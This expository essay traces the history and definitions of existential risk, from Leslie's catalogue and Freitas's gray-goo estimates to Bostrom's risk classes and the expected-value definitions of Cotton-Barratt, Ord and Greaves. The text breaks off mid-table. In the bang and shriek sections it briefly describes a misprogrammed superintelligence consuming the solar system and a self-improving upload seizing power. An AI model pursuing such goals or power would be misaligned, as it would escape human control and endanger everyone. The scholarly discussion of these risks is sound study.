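# The analytical framework for existential risk: how it was built around 2000 and how it is used

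## How the study of human extinction stood around 2000

The Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an existential risk, in slightly different words, as one that threatens the extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life or the permanent and drastic loss of its potential. His paper *Existential Risks* (Bostrom 2002) also classified such risks, suggested some ways of estimating their probability and gave a rule of thumb for deciding what to do about them. *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life* (Beard and Torres 2024), a history of the subject, dates existential risk studies as a unified field from that paper. People had worried about human extinction long before then, and a few had done serious work on it, but nobody had developed a method that others could apply to any threat.

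### One threat at a time

Scientists first took a human-made end of the world seriously because of nuclear weapons. Some of the people who built the first atomic bomb wondered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, though they soon dismissed the idea. Veterans of the bomb project founded the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1945, and in 1957 the philosopher Bertrand Russell and the physicist Joseph Rotblat started the Pugwash Conferences, which kept scientists on the two sides of the Cold War in contact (Beard and Bronson, 2023, *A Brief History of Existential Risk*). The main fear in those years was that radioactive particles would spread around the globe.

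In the early 1980s attention moved to the climate. Firestorms in cities could push soot into the stratosphere, where it would block sunlight and ruin harvests worldwide, an effect the atmospheric scientist Richard Turco named "nuclear winter". The astronomer Carl Sagan and four colleagues published a model of it in *Science*. Beard and Torres trace part of the inspiration for this work to a 1980 paper by Luis and Walter Alvarez, who argued that an asteroid had killed the dinosaurs by filling the sky with dust. Many scientists still doubted that such global catastrophes happened, until the identification of the Chicxulub crater in Mexico in 1990 convinced most of them.

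Nanotechnology had a disaster scenario too, which became known as "gray goo". In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer Eric Drexler imagined machines the size of bacteria that could copy themselves from ordinary living matter. He warned that if such replicators got loose and outcompeted natural bacteria, they could reduce the biosphere to dust in days.

All of this research used roughly the same method, which was to take one trigger, trace the chain of causes from it to the catastrophe, and look for a link to break. The method suits a sudden shock such as an asteroid impact, but it doesn't help anyone decide whether asteroids deserve more attention than engineered viruses.

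### Leslie's catalogue

Some books covered the whole range. According to Beard and Bronson, Isaac Asimov's *A Choice of Catastrophes* (1979) was the first non-fiction book to classify possible existential catastrophes. The Canadian philosopher John Leslie was the more important forerunner. His *The End of the World* (1996) starts with war, pollution and disease, moves on to "other dangers", and then discusses how to judge risks and why anyone should want to prolong human history.

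Leslie listed many dangers and was unusually open-minded for the time about what to include. He covered threats that people already recognised, namely nuclear war, biological weapons, ozone loss and the greenhouse effect. He added natural disasters such as volcanic eruptions and nearby supernovae, and human-made ones that included genetic engineering, nanotechnology, computers and accidents in high-energy physics. Another category covered risks from philosophy, including negative utilitarianism, the doctrine that reducing suffering is all that matters, which might seem to imply that all life should be ended. Two of the groups ended with a catch-all for "something-we-know-not-what".

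In *The end is nigh*, a newspaper summary of the book, Leslie (1996) also estimated the total risk of extinction within five centuries. The estimate started at 5 per cent, a "guesstimate" from the separate dangers, and rose to 40 per cent because of the doomsday argument, a controversial argument based on our place in the order of human births. The book itself gives humanity a chance of survival "perhaps as high as 70 per cent", which puts the risk closer to 30 per cent.

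Ronald Bracewell, an electrical engineer at Stanford, reviewed the book in Times Higher Education ("Apocalypse sooner or later", 1996) and objected, among other things, to how Leslie arrived at this figure. Leslie had declined to combine the separate probabilities because the total could not exceed 100 per cent. Bracewell pointed out that actuaries combine risks of death all the time. If two independent hazards carry risks of 10 and 20 per cent, the chance of surviving both is 0.9 × 0.8, or 72 per cent, and adding more hazards will never push the total risk past 100 per cent. He complained that after so much technical discussion Leslie had fallen back on what he felt "inclined to say". Bracewell's criticism is fair about the arithmetic, but it helps less with the harder problem of estimating each risk when the hazard is a technology that nobody has built.

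### Joy and Freitas in 2000

The subject reached a much larger public in April 2000, when *Wired* published "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" by Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems. Dixon (2000), in *Manifest Technology*, called it a controversial cover story. Joy worried about genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics. An atomic bomb takes rare materials and the resources of a state, but the new technologies might need neither, and some of their products could copy themselves. Joy concluded that humanity should give up certain lines of research.

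Within weeks, John Seely Brown and Paul Duguid (2000), two researchers associated with Xerox's Palo Alto laboratory, replied with *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists*, which accused Joy of tunnel vision. They recalled that enthusiasts in the 1950s had expected a nuclear power plant in every home, but that protest movements, regulators, treaties and the frightened neighbours of Chernobyl and Three Mile Island had slowed the industry to a crawl. They expected society to push back against the new technologies as well. They also thought futurists tend to count "1, 2, 3 . . . a million", treating every step after the first as trivial. This is a good objection to forecasts that ignore how people respond. But people lived through Chernobyl and Three Mile Island and learned from them, and no one could learn from a catastrophe that left no survivors.

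Robert Freitas, a research scientist at the nanotechnology company Zyvex, responded to the same discussion with calculations. Freitas (2000), in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, asked how quickly self-copying machines could consume the living world ("ecophagy" means eating the environment). At its simplest the model is exponential growth:

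M(t) = M₀ · e^(t/τ)

Here M₀ is the mass of the first machine, M(t) is the total mass of the machines after time t, and τ is the time a machine takes to replicate. Freitas assumed a replication time of 100 seconds and a smallest plausible machine of about 70 million atoms, with a mass of 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁸ kilograms. The world's living matter contains enough carbon for about 1.2 × 10¹⁵ kilograms of machines. Solving for t gives 100 × ln(1.2 × 10¹⁵ / 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁸), or about 7,600 seconds, so on paper the machines would consume the biosphere in a little over two hours.

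Freitas then added physical limits. Machines released at a single site and carried by the wind would need more than three weeks to get around the planet, although an attacker could avoid that delay by releasing them in many places. Heat would be harder to avoid, because fast replication on this scale would give off so much that infrared sensors would quickly detect it. Replicators slow enough to warm the planet by only about 4°C would take some 20 months to finish, which Freitas considered ample time to respond. He judged accidental gray goo highly unlikely, since a machine able to consume everything would require long, deliberate design. He recommended satellite monitoring, research on defences and an immediate moratorium on artificial life experiments in non-biological hardware.

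Readers on the Extropians mailing list, an internet forum for enthusiasts of radical technology, criticised Freitas's paper in detail within days. Finney (2000), in *Freitas on Gray Goo*, thanked Freitas for "hard numbers" in a debate that had few, but raised several concerns. Yudkowsky (2000), in *Re: Freitas on Gray Goo*, endorsed the most damaging one, which was that Freitas had matched defensive machines sophisticated enough to inspect every cell on Earth against attackers less efficient than green plants. By the time anyone could build such a defence, a cruder attacker could have destroyed the world many times over. The result therefore depends heavily on which technology arrives first, which the growth equation does not account for.

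*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a technical survey of self-copying devices, gives another argument against Joy's proposal to abandon the research: a ban would fail, and in the meantime it would mostly delay the responsible groups working on defences.

### What was missing

By the end of 2000, the literature included a climate model of nuclear war, a well-supported theory of asteroid impacts, a quantitative study of runaway nanomachines and a philosopher's survey of almost every other threat. These works did not form a common analysis, partly because they described different outcomes. Sagan wrote about the destruction of global civilisation, with extinction as a real possibility, Leslie wrote about extinction itself, and Freitas calculated the loss of the biosphere. None of them had a settled way to treat a future in which people survive but never recover what they had, or never progress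 any further.

Threats were hard to compare without a shared idea of the outcome. A policymaker with a fixed budget could have read all of these authors and still not known whether to spend it on telescopes or vaccines.

Another problem was that most serious threats left little evidence to study. Asteroids were an exception, because they leave craters and astronomers can count the bodies that cross Earth's orbit. Bostrom cites an estimate that an object at least a kilometre wide hits the planet about once every half a million years. He observed that societies learned to live with fires, epidemics and car accidents by trial and error, which does not work for a disaster that can happen only once. He was surprised by how little systematic work existed, and complained that scholars had written more about the dung fly than about existential risks.

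That complaint gives Leslie somewhat too little credit, as does Beard and Torres's statement that earlier work had tended to focus on specific scenarios. Leslie considered a wide range of risks, was willing to assign probabilities to unprecedented events, and made an ethical argument for caring about the result. The larger novelties in Bostrom's paper were its attention to lost potential as well as extinction, and its attempt to move from a list of dangers to a rule for setting priorities.

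### The circle behind the framework

Bostrom's paper came out of a small, mostly American network of technologists and philosophers who argued with one another online and at conferences, rather than out of academic risk analysis. One of their meeting places was the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation in Palo Alto, California. It published safety guidelines for the field and carried Freitas's *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy* on its website.

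Many in the network were transhumanists, people who think humanity should use technology to overcome its biological limits, including ageing and the present bounds of intelligence. Transhumanist communities had formed in the late 1980s and the 1990s, helped by the internet. According to Beard and Torres, transhumanists had a strong reason to ask how to develop technologies safely, because the future they hoped for depended on the ones that looked most capable of killing everyone.

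The Singularity Institute was part of the same community. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had criticised Freitas on the Extropians list, founded it to work on artificial intelligence that would surpass human intelligence. Beard and Torres date the founding to 2005, but that must be too late, because Bostrom's paper cites a 2001 text by Yudkowsky, *Friendly AI*, from the institute's website. The economist Robin Hanson had perhaps the widest influence on Bostrom's paper. He wrote or co-wrote eight of its 104 references, on subjects from betting markets in scientific claims to why we see no alien civilisations.

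This background helped Bostrom by making him take seriously technologies that most scholars of risk ignored. The drawback was that it also shaped the paper's judgements. The paper roughly ranks extinction scenarios and puts deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first, ahead of nuclear war. Several of the paper's categories also refer to a "posthuman" future that many readers would not recognise as a goal.

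### From a talk to a journal article

Bostrom presented an early version in April 2001, at a special-interest session of the Foresight Institute's Senior Associates Gathering in Palo Alto. A longer draft went online soon afterwards. In *Paper Analyzes Human Extinction Scenarios*, a short notice on the institute's website, he called the draft a "beefed-up" version of the talk, asked for comments and wondered whether it might become a Foresight white paper.

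It became a journal article instead, published in March 2002 in the ninth volume of the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*. In the acknowledgements, Bostrom thanks Leslie, Freitas, Hanson and several anonymous referees for comments, and Joy and the ethicist Peter Singer for discussions, so the main forerunners all had some contact with the text. He explains in a footnote that he wrote the passage on counter-terrorism and civil defence before the attacks of 11 September 2001.

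Bostrom was in Yale's philosophy department when the paper appeared, according to the University of Oxford's archive entry. Readers often associate the paper with Oxford, though, and the copy on Bostrom's website has "Oxford University" under the author's name. Bostrom did not set up Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which did most to develop the framework, until 2005.

### Subjective probability and expected value

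The framework relies on two ideas that are older than the subject. The first, subjective probability, addresses the lack of precedents for human extinction. A subjective probability is the degree of belief that the available evidence supports, as opposed to an objective chance or a measured frequency. Suppose someone tosses a coin and covers it with a cup. The outcome is already settled, but for a person who has not looked, the probability of heads is still 50 per cent. If a witness who reports coin tosses correctly nine times out of ten then says "heads", this new evidence raises the probability to 90 per cent, even though the coin is unchanged.

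Bostrom applies the same reasoning to the first atomic test. We now know that the explosion could not have ignited the atmosphere, but the test counted as an existential risk until the physicists knew that, because people have to act on the evidence they have at the time. *Thomas Moynihan on the History of Existential Risk*, Hear This Idea's summary of an interview with the historian, traces this use of probability to the eighteenth-century minister Thomas Bayes, whose rule made it possible to reason numerically about events without repeated trials.

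Such estimates of extinction risk are difficult to check. A weather forecaster who announces a 70 per cent chance of rain on a hundred days can count how often it rained, but nobody can do that for extinction. Betting odds, a common way to measure what people really believe, do not help either. As Bostrom remarks, only a fool would bet on human extinction, since there is no chance of collecting. Leslie's estimate moved between 5, 30 and 40 per cent, which gives a fair idea of how much one careful person's judgement can vary.

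Expected value is the sum of the values of all possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. If one hazard has a 1 in 10 chance of killing 1,000 people and another has a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing a million, the expected number of deaths is 100 for the first and 1,000 for the second. By this measure, the second hazard is ten times worse even though it is much less likely. That is why Bostrom could argue that existential risks would merit very serious attention even if their combined probability were only about 1 per cent.

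The method is sensitive to errors in the probability estimates. If the million-death hazard has a probability of 1 in 100,000 rather than 1 in 1,000, its expected toll falls to 10 deaths and it ranks below the other hazard. For a hazard without precedent, the choice between those estimates may depend on one analyst's judgement.

An analyst who uses the framework has to do its tasks in order. The first is to define the outcome, because nobody can estimate its probability without knowing what would count. The analyst then sorts the scenarios that fit the definition, which exposes gaps and overlaps, and estimates how likely they are. The next task is to judge how much humanity would lose and compare that with other harms. The last is to choose what to do first, which depends on both the size of the danger and what extra effort would change. In 2002, Bostrom guessed that a million dollars would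 make a vast difference to research on existential risks but almost no difference if spent on world peace.

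## Deciding what counts as an existential risk

An analyst first has to decide which events to study. Bostrom described the size of a risk by its scope (how many people it threatens), its intensity (how badly it would affect each of them) and its probability. He set probability aside at first and combined scope and intensity in a grid, which gave six kinds of risk.

| Scope | Endurable | Terminal |
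|---|---|---|
| Personal | A stolen car | A fatal car crash |
| Local | A recession in one country | Genocide |
| Global | Thinning of the ozone layer | Existential risk |

People can recover from an endurable harm or find a way to live with it. A terminal harm kills them, or cripples them so badly and irreversibly that they can't live the life they wanted. By this standard, a life sentence in prison is terminal for one person, and permanent enslavement is terminal for a whole people.

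Under the grid, an event is an existential catastrophe if it would affect all of humanity and humanity could never recover from it. A world war fought with conventional weapons would affect everyone, but the survivors could eventually rebuild, so Bostrom called it endurable. He did not mean that such a war would be acceptable, and he noted that it could be terminal for persecuted groups.

Bostrom's 2002 definition sets the same test by requiring an outcome that would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Writers often omit the second half. Torres (2015), in *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, observes that many use the term only for threats to the survival of our species, and gives the website of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk as an example.

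Ageing would also count as an existential risk under the 2002 grid. It is global because it affects everyone, and terminal because it kills everyone who doesn't die of something else first. Yet it does not threaten humanity's future, because new generations keep replacing the old. According to Torres, this case prompted Bostrom to add a further level of scope by 2008, for harms that affect future generations as well as the present one.

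In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2013) refined the scale again. He defined a "trans-generational" harm as one that lasts for many generations, and a "pan-generational" harm as one that affects all or almost all future generations. He also replaced "terminal" with "crushing". Under his revised scale, an existential risk is both pan-generational and crushing. The definition includes "premature extinction" and the permanent and drastic destruction of the potential for "desirable future development".

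The word "premature" is in the definition because humanity will eventually die out whatever anyone does. Greaves (2023) points out in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that extinction would not be a catastrophe in any sense that matters for decisions if it came only when the laws of thermodynamics made further life impossible.

Torres thinks the expanded grid still confuses space with time, since "local" and "global" describe space while "transgenerational" describes time. A mutation in one person's reproductive cells affects a single individual today but could affect all of that person's descendants. Torres would therefore measure the two separately and call a risk existential if it is global in space, transgenerational in time and terminal in intensity. This definition is tidier, although it covers much the same events.

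A second objection is to the word "permanent". If civilisation lay in ruins for a billion years and then recovered, the damage would not have been permanent, and Torres finds it odd that such a disaster would not count as existential. The words "almost all" in Bostrom's account of pan-generational scope help a little, but they do not specify how long the damage must last.

### A risk of something impossible

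The grid covers only how bad an event would be. Whether there is a risk of the event depends on subjective probability, which changes with new evidence. The worry that the first atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere is an example of such a change.

At a meeting of physicists in Berkeley in 1942, Edward Teller raised the possibility that a fission bomb might heat the atmosphere so much that nitrogen nuclei would fuse, and that the heat from each fusion would trigger others. Wiescher and Langanke (2024) recount in *Manhattan Project astrophysics* that Robert Oppenheimer travelled to see Arthur Compton, who led the project's laboratory in Chicago, and that the two decided they needed more experiments. Meanwhile, Hans Bethe calculated how readily two nitrogen nuclei would penetrate each other. He recalled in an interview with Horgan, in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, that he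 found the reaction "just incredibly unlikely".

Bethe's result was theoretical, because nobody had measured how often such nuclei fuse. When the physicists tested the bomb in July 1945, they had good reason to expect the atmosphere to survive but no experimental data to prove it.

Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller gave a fuller analysis in a classified report the following year. They reasoned that a fire in the air can spread only if the reactions produce energy faster than the hot gas radiates it away. When unsure of a quantity, they chose the assumption that made such a fire more likely. They assumed that every fusion released 17.7 million electronvolts, all of it available to heat the air, and they based the chance of a reaction on the full geometric size of the nuclei. Even so, the losses always exceeded the gains. The ratio of losses to gains, which they called the safety factor,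 shrank as the temperature rose. They asked for further work because the argument was complicated and the experimental basis poor.

Wiescher and Langanke read the report as leaving open a danger from much larger bombs. The abstract does mention such bombs, but the longer extract in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* adds that in a fireball that big, electrons would pass energy to light, which would cool the air further. In the 1950s, physicists at Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator to measure the reactions and found that fusion was less likely than Teller's group had assumed. The Soviet Union's 50-megaton test in 1961 did not ignite the atmosphere.

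Ignition would have been an existential catastrophe on any definition. This work changed only its probability, which was small but real in 1942 and fell as the calculations and measurements came in. That is why Bostrom can count the first test as an existential risk.

Bostrom asks for the best current estimate of the probability. A worry without any physical reasoning behind it should get an estimate close to zero, so an idle fear does not count as an existential risk. Teller's worry, by contrast, had a definite mechanism and took real work to dismiss.

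### Measuring the loss in expected value

Bostrom's definition runs into difficulty when humanity has only a slim chance of recovery. Cotton-Barratt and Ord, two researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute, showed this in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope* (2015) with two examples in which a totalitarian regime takes over the world.

In the first example, nobody can escape the regime, which lasts for thousands of years until a supervolcano kills everyone. Under a definition that counts only extinction, the catastrophe is the eruption, even though the future was already lost when the regime took control. Bostrom's definition correctly counts this as an existential catastrophe from the start, because the takeover permanently destroyed humanity's potential.

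In the second case, there is a slight chance that humanity will get free. The takeover still seems to be an existential catastrophe, since people would have the same reasons to prevent it. But if humanity later escapes, the loss will not have been permanent. Cotton-Barratt and Ord attribute this problem to treating potential as something humanity either has or lacks. They propose defining an existential catastrophe instead as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value.

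In an invented example, a long and flourishing future is worth 100 units, while extinction and permanent dictatorship are both worth nothing. Humanity starts with a 70 per cent chance of flourishing. A dictatorship then takes over, and people have a 2 per cent chance of overthrowing it and getting back to where they were.

Before the takeover: 0.70 × 100 + 0.30 × 0 = 70

After the takeover: 0.02 × 70 + 0.98 × 0 = 1.4

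Loss: (70 − 1.4) / 70 = 98 per cent

The takeover is an existential catastrophe as soon as it happens, whatever happens later. If the chance of escape were 40 per cent, the takeover would reduce the expected value by 60 per cent, to 28. The analyst must decide whether that is a "large fraction", because there is no natural threshold.

Suppose the regime then closes off the last means of escape. Expected value drops from 1.4 to 0, and because that is all that was left, Cotton-Barratt and Ord would count a second existential catastrophe. A regional war that cut the chance of flourishing from 70 to 68 per cent would lower expected value by 2 units, which is more than 1.4, but it would be nowhere near an existential catastrophe because 2 is such a small part of 70. The label therefore does not rank events by how much they lower expected value, so an analyst choosing what to prevent needs the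 amounts as well.

If the outcome with a 2 per cent chance occurs, expected value rises from 1.4 back to 70. Cotton-Barratt and Ord call a gain of this kind an existential eucatastrophe, after J. R. R. Tolkien's word for the sudden happy turn in a fairy tale. They call the chance of one an existential hope. Their main historical example of a eucatastrophe is the origin of life, which may have made the Earth's future worth vastly more.

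They suggest that people who try to make the world robustly prepared for whatever comes are already pursuing existential hope. Greaves finds the connection unclear, since much of that preparation guards against further dangers and is therefore ordinary risk reduction. She adds that the two aims often coincide. If a good outcome is about as likely as not, making it more likely both lowers existential risk and raises existential hope. The aims differ when the good outcome is already close to certain, because its arrival would then add little, while its failure to arrive would mean losing nearly everything.

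### Judging before or after the event

Cotton-Barratt and Ord judge an event by the prospects it leaves, but an analyst could also judge it by how things turn out. Greaves distinguishes ex post definitions, which use the value actually lost because of the event, from ex ante definitions, which use the loss one could expect at the time.

The ex post version is simple, and Greaves considers it reasonable, but under it nobody living just after a takeover could be sure that a catastrophe had happened, because the dictatorship might still fall. It also counts some strange cases as catastrophes. Suppose someone helps a stranger across the road, the delay changes which children people later have, and a century later one of their descendants becomes a permanent world dictator. Helping the stranger would then count as a catastrophe, because it led to the loss of nearly everything. Greaves allows that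 one could live with this result, since it gives nobody a reason to stop helping strangers, but she prefers an ex ante definition.

That choice requires a decision about which probabilities to use. Cotton-Barratt and Ord had objective probabilities in mind. Greaves favours evidential probabilities, which measure how strongly a body of evidence supports a claim, whether or not anyone has worked this out correctly. With evidential probabilities, a person's bad mood can't count as an existential catastrophe just because it makes them gloomy about the future.

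Greaves uses the example of a secret lock-in to show that discovering an existential catastrophe can look like the catastrophe itself. In the example, a dictatorship takes over, and people reasonably hope to overthrow it. Only the inner circle knows that its technology has made the regime permanent. Years later the public finds out. If we simply update on the news, expected value collapses at that point, even though the loss happened years earlier.

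Greaves's solution is an operation called counterfactual imaging. Ordinary updating asks what we should believe on learning that an event has occurred. Imaging asks what would follow if the event were to occur, with everything before it left as it was. Finding out about the lock-in would not make the regime any more permanent than it already was, so imaging on the discovery leaves the chance of recovery unchanged, while imaging on the original takeover reduces it. With this operation, an event C is an existential catastrophe if

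E(V) − E_C(V) > α × [E(V) − E_X(V)]

E(V) is the expected value of the future on the evidence held before the event, and E_C(V) is the expected value after imaging on C. X is the immediate but painless extinction of humanity, so the bracket on the right is the whole value of humanity's future. The fraction α is the threshold, which Greaves would accept setting at either 90 or 50 per cent. In the invented example, the left side is 68.6. With the stricter threshold, the right side is 0.9 × 70 = 63, so the takeover qualifies.

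Using extinction as the benchmark assumes that extinction would be enormously bad, which people with some moral views deny. Greaves accepts that they would need a different benchmark.

She also requires the loss to be permanent, and uses another imagined case to show why. A sadist creates an astronomical number of people this century, tortures them all, and dies, after which life goes back to normal. The suffering could outweigh everything the rest of the future is expected to hold, but the episode would not resemble the events that worry people who study existential risk, which permanently lower future prospects. "Permanent" has to describe the losses expected at the time of the event. If it meant that recovery never actually happens, the definition would have the same problem that Cotton-Barratt and Ord found in Bostrom's wording.

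### What "potential" could mean

Most of the literature still defines existential catastrophe by the loss of potential. Ord (2020) gives the shortest version in *The Precipice*: "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". He doesn't list extinction separately because it also destroys that potential. He includes cases where a remote chance of recovery remains, but doesn't specify exactly how remote it must be.

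Greaves considers three definitions of "potential". The first is the value of the best future that is still possible. On this definition, hardly anything could reduce humanity's potential, since almost any future remains possible in some far-fetched way. Even after extinction, a quantum fluctuation could in principle put every atom of humanity back in place. A dictatorship with a 1 per cent chance of overthrow would not count as an existential catastrophe, because the best future would still be possible.

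The obvious fix is to count only realistic possibilities. That requires probabilities, and an analyst who weights every future by its probability is calculating expected value, which is the second reading.

On the third reading, potential is the value we could expect if humanity behaved as well as it could from now on. Greaves rejects this too, since many existential catastrophes are bad precisely because people will not behave well. Under a permanent dictatorship, the best course of action might be for the dictator to resign, so humanity's potential would still count as high on this reading.

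Greaves concludes that "potential", properly defined, is equivalent to expected value, and that official definitions would be clearer without the word. This seems right for deciding which events count. "Potential" is still easier to explain to someone unfamiliar with expected value, which may be why it has lasted. Cotton-Barratt and Ord recommend saying "extinction risk" when one means only extinction, also because it is easier to explain.

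### Four cases

The definitions agree about an asteroid that kills everyone. Their differences show up in less obvious cases.

| Case | Bostrom, 2013 wording | *The Precipice* | Expected value (Cotton-Barratt and Ord; Greaves) | Value judged after the event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regional nuclear war | No | No | No, if long-run prospects barely change | Only if it did ruin the future |
| World dictatorship that lasts ten years | No | Only if recovery looked remote | Only if it looked likely to last | No |
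| Dictatorship that seemed permanent but fell by luck | No, in hindsight | Yes | Yes, followed by a eucatastrophe | No |
| Sentient successors replace humans | No, if they keep the potential for desirable development | No, if they are moral agents | Depends on how good their future is likely to be | Depends on how good their future is |

Bostrom used a war between India and Pakistan as an example of something that is not an existential risk, though it could destroy the cities involved. Whether such a war poses an existential risk depends on what it sets off. If it had a 1 per cent chance of drawing in other powers and ending civilisation for good, it would carry an existential risk without being an existential catastrophe itself. An analyst should therefore consider the war's possible consequences before ruling it out.

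He also used a Nazi-style Reich lasting a decade as an example of an endurable disaster. The example specifies the regime's length, but people living under it in its first year would not know that it had nine years left. If the evidence suggested that it would last forever, the expected-value definition would count the takeover as an existential catastrophe at that moment. The ten-year regime and the one that fell by luck might look exactly alike on the day they began. A definition that gives both the same label on that day is more useful to someone deciding whether to resist, though a historian might prefer to judge by what happened.

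Replacement by successors is harder to classify. If *Homo sapiens* slowly evolved into a wiser and kinder species, our species would be extinct, but nothing would necessarily have gone wrong. Bostrom avoids counting this as a catastrophe by defining existential risk in terms of intelligent life that originates on Earth. Greaves adds "sentient", because a world full of clever machines with no experiences might contain nothing of value. She still sees an exception, since such machines could go on to create large numbers of happy beings.

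Torres raises the opposite case. Engineers copy the mind of a religious extremist into a computer, and the copies multiply, improve themselves and kill every human being before building a great civilisation in space. Intelligent life from Earth has survived and, on one view, has fulfilled its potential. Read literally, Bostrom's 2002 definition does not cover this scenario, although according to Torres he does regard such an annihilation of humanity as a catastrophe. The word "desirable" in the 2013 version makes it easier for him to classify it that way. Torres suggests defining the victims as the current population or any future population that we care about. The scenario then counts as a catastrophe, but the result depends on who "we" are and whom we care about.

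### Whose idea of potential?

The same difficulty affects every definition that mentions potential. Torres argues that Bostrom's use of the word assumes the transhumanist values of becoming posthuman and of ever more productivity, information processing and growth. An anarcho-primitivist might reply that humanity will reach its full potential only when it returns to hunting and gathering. Others would measure progress by happiness instead of economic output. Torres thinks no fact could settle such a dispute.

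Bostrom's 2002 paper gives this charge some support, and not only through its references to a posthuman future. He noted that what counts as an existential risk depends heavily on the meaning of "desirable". If a good future has to include many of the people alive today, then even a smooth transition to a posthuman world would be a major existential risk if it took eighty years, because nearly all of them would be dead by then. He called this a profound problem about value and left it unresolved.

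*Longtermist (especially x-risk) terminology has biasing assumptions* (Arepo, 2022), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives a less exotic example, in which humanity lives happily on Earth until the sun dies but never settles other planets. This counts as an existential catastrophe because humanity has lost almost everything it might have achieved. Arepo accepts the moral view that would justify this classification but objects to building it into the vocabulary, and recommends treating how long civilisation lasts and how good life in it is as separate questions.

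One reply is that the definition need not specify what humanity's potential consists of. Ord speaks of humanity because humans are the only beings we know of who respond to moral arguments. Their potential includes what they could do for animals or for successors of another kind, as well as for themselves. Someone who wants a smaller, quieter world can accept this much, because extinction would end the chance of that world too.

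Bostrom made a related argument in 2013, based on option value, which is the value of being able to choose later with better knowledge. He argued that because we may be badly confused about what is worth pursuing, we have reason to keep our options open, and to preserve and improve our ability to recognise what is valuable and steer towards it. On this reading, a permanent dictatorship is an existential catastrophe because it prevents people from correcting their mistakes, and we can judge this without knowing what the best future looks like.

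This answers the anarcho-primitivist fairly well, since a hunter-gatherer society that people could leave again would still have its options. It works less well for Arepo's contented, Earth-bound civilisation. If its people have thought carefully and decided to stay for good, they have given up an enormous range of futures, and an analyst still has to judge whether those futures were worth having. Replacing "potential" with "expected value" does not avoid the question, because Cotton-Barratt and Ord use "value" for whatever we care about. Two analysts can therefore agree on every probability and still disagree about whether staying on Earth was a catastrophe.

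## Sorting existential risks into classes

A definition lets an analyst decide whether a scenario is an existential risk, but it doesn't show whether a list of such scenarios is complete or whether two entries describe the same danger. Sorting the scenarios into classes helps with both. An analyst who adds up their probabilities will count some disasters twice if the classes overlap and leave others out if there are gaps. A good classification can also show that the same precaution would reduce very different dangers.

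The right way to classify existential risks depends on the question. Sorting them by outcome helps show how much humanity stands to lose, but preventing that loss requires knowing how disasters start and why nobody stops them.

### Bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers

Bostrom's 2002 paper sorts existential risks into four classes by outcome. In a bang, intelligent life from Earth dies out in a fairly sudden disaster. In a crunch, people survive but never develop into posthumans. In a shriek, a posthuman world arises but contains only a narrow band of what was possible and desirable. In a whimper, a posthuman civilisation gradually and irreversibly loses almost everything we value.

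Bostrom ranked the bangs roughly by how likely he thought each was to cause extinction.

| Rank | Scenario | Bostrom's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Deliberate misuse of nanotechnology | Destructive self-copying machines looked easier to build than a defence against them, and would need no rare materials or large factories |
| 2 | Nuclear war | Russia and the United States still had huge arsenals, and the effects on the climate were uncertain |
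| 3 | Shutdown of a simulation | We may be living in a computer simulation that someone could switch off |
| 4 | Badly programmed superintelligence | Its makers might by mistake give it goals that lead it to wipe out humanity |
| 5 | Engineered disease | Someone could design a virus that spreads unnoticed and then kills most of its victims |
| 6 | Accidental release of nanomachines | Careful engineering could make this very unlikely, but military use might bring serious risks of accident |
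| 7 | Something unforeseen | Future science may reveal new ways to destroy the world |
| 8 | Physics disaster | The known examples seem impossible, but physicists keep discovering strange phenomena |
| 9 | Natural disease | The growth of travel, the food trade and city living helps infections spread |
| 10 | Asteroid or comet impact | The risk is real but very small, and a rocket might divert the object |
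| 11 | Runaway global warming | Technology will, he hoped, be able to counter it in time |

To illustrate the fourth scenario, Bostrom imagined a person asking a superintelligence, a machine far cleverer than any human, to solve a mathematical problem. The machine turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculator, killing the person who asked. As evidence for the fifth, he cited a recent case in which Australian researchers trying to make a contraceptive virus for mice accidentally created a mousepox virus that killed all unvaccinated mice and half of the vaccinated ones.

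Bostrom offered the ranking as a basis for discussion and attached no numbers to it. By putting "something unforeseen" seventh, above natural disease and asteroids, he implied that a danger missing from his list was more likely than either to kill everyone. He left out supervolcanoes, loss of biodiversity and a gradual decline in human fertility because he thought them too unlikely to cause extinction.

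A crunch could follow a disaster that some people survive. Earlier generations might have used up the coal, oil and minerals that are easiest to reach, although records of our technology would help the survivors rebuild. A crunch could also happen without any destruction if a religious or ecological movement took over the world and used surveillance or mind control to stop progress for good. Bostrom considered crunches much less likely than bangs.

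Shrieks are harder to recognise, because an analyst must first decide what a desirable future would contain. In one of Bostrom's examples, an upload (a human mind transferred to a computer) makes itself more intelligent, which helps it find further improvements. It takes power before anyone else can catch up, and the future then reflects the wishes of one selfish person.

Whimpers take the longest to unfold. In one example, a race to colonise space, groups that spent all their resources on sending out more probes would outnumber those that kept some for art or friendship. Bostrom thought this risk already mattered because such a race might be impossible to stop once it began. He thought future generations could deal with another whimper, conquest by aliens.

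### From posthumanity to technological maturity

The 2002 classes do not cover the slow extinction of ordinary human beings. If fertility declined over several centuries until nobody was left, the extinction would be too gradual to count as a bang. It would not be a crunch, because human life would not continue, and it would not be a shriek or a whimper, because both require a posthuman civilisation.

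Bostrom's 2013 paper, *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, closes this gap. It drops the requirement that extinction be sudden and replaces posthumanity with technological maturity, meaning the capabilities to bring economic productivity and control over nature close to the feasible maximum. A mature civilisation could presumably settle other star systems and create new kinds of minds.

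| Class | What happens | Subclasses |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | Humanity dies out before reaching technological maturity | None |
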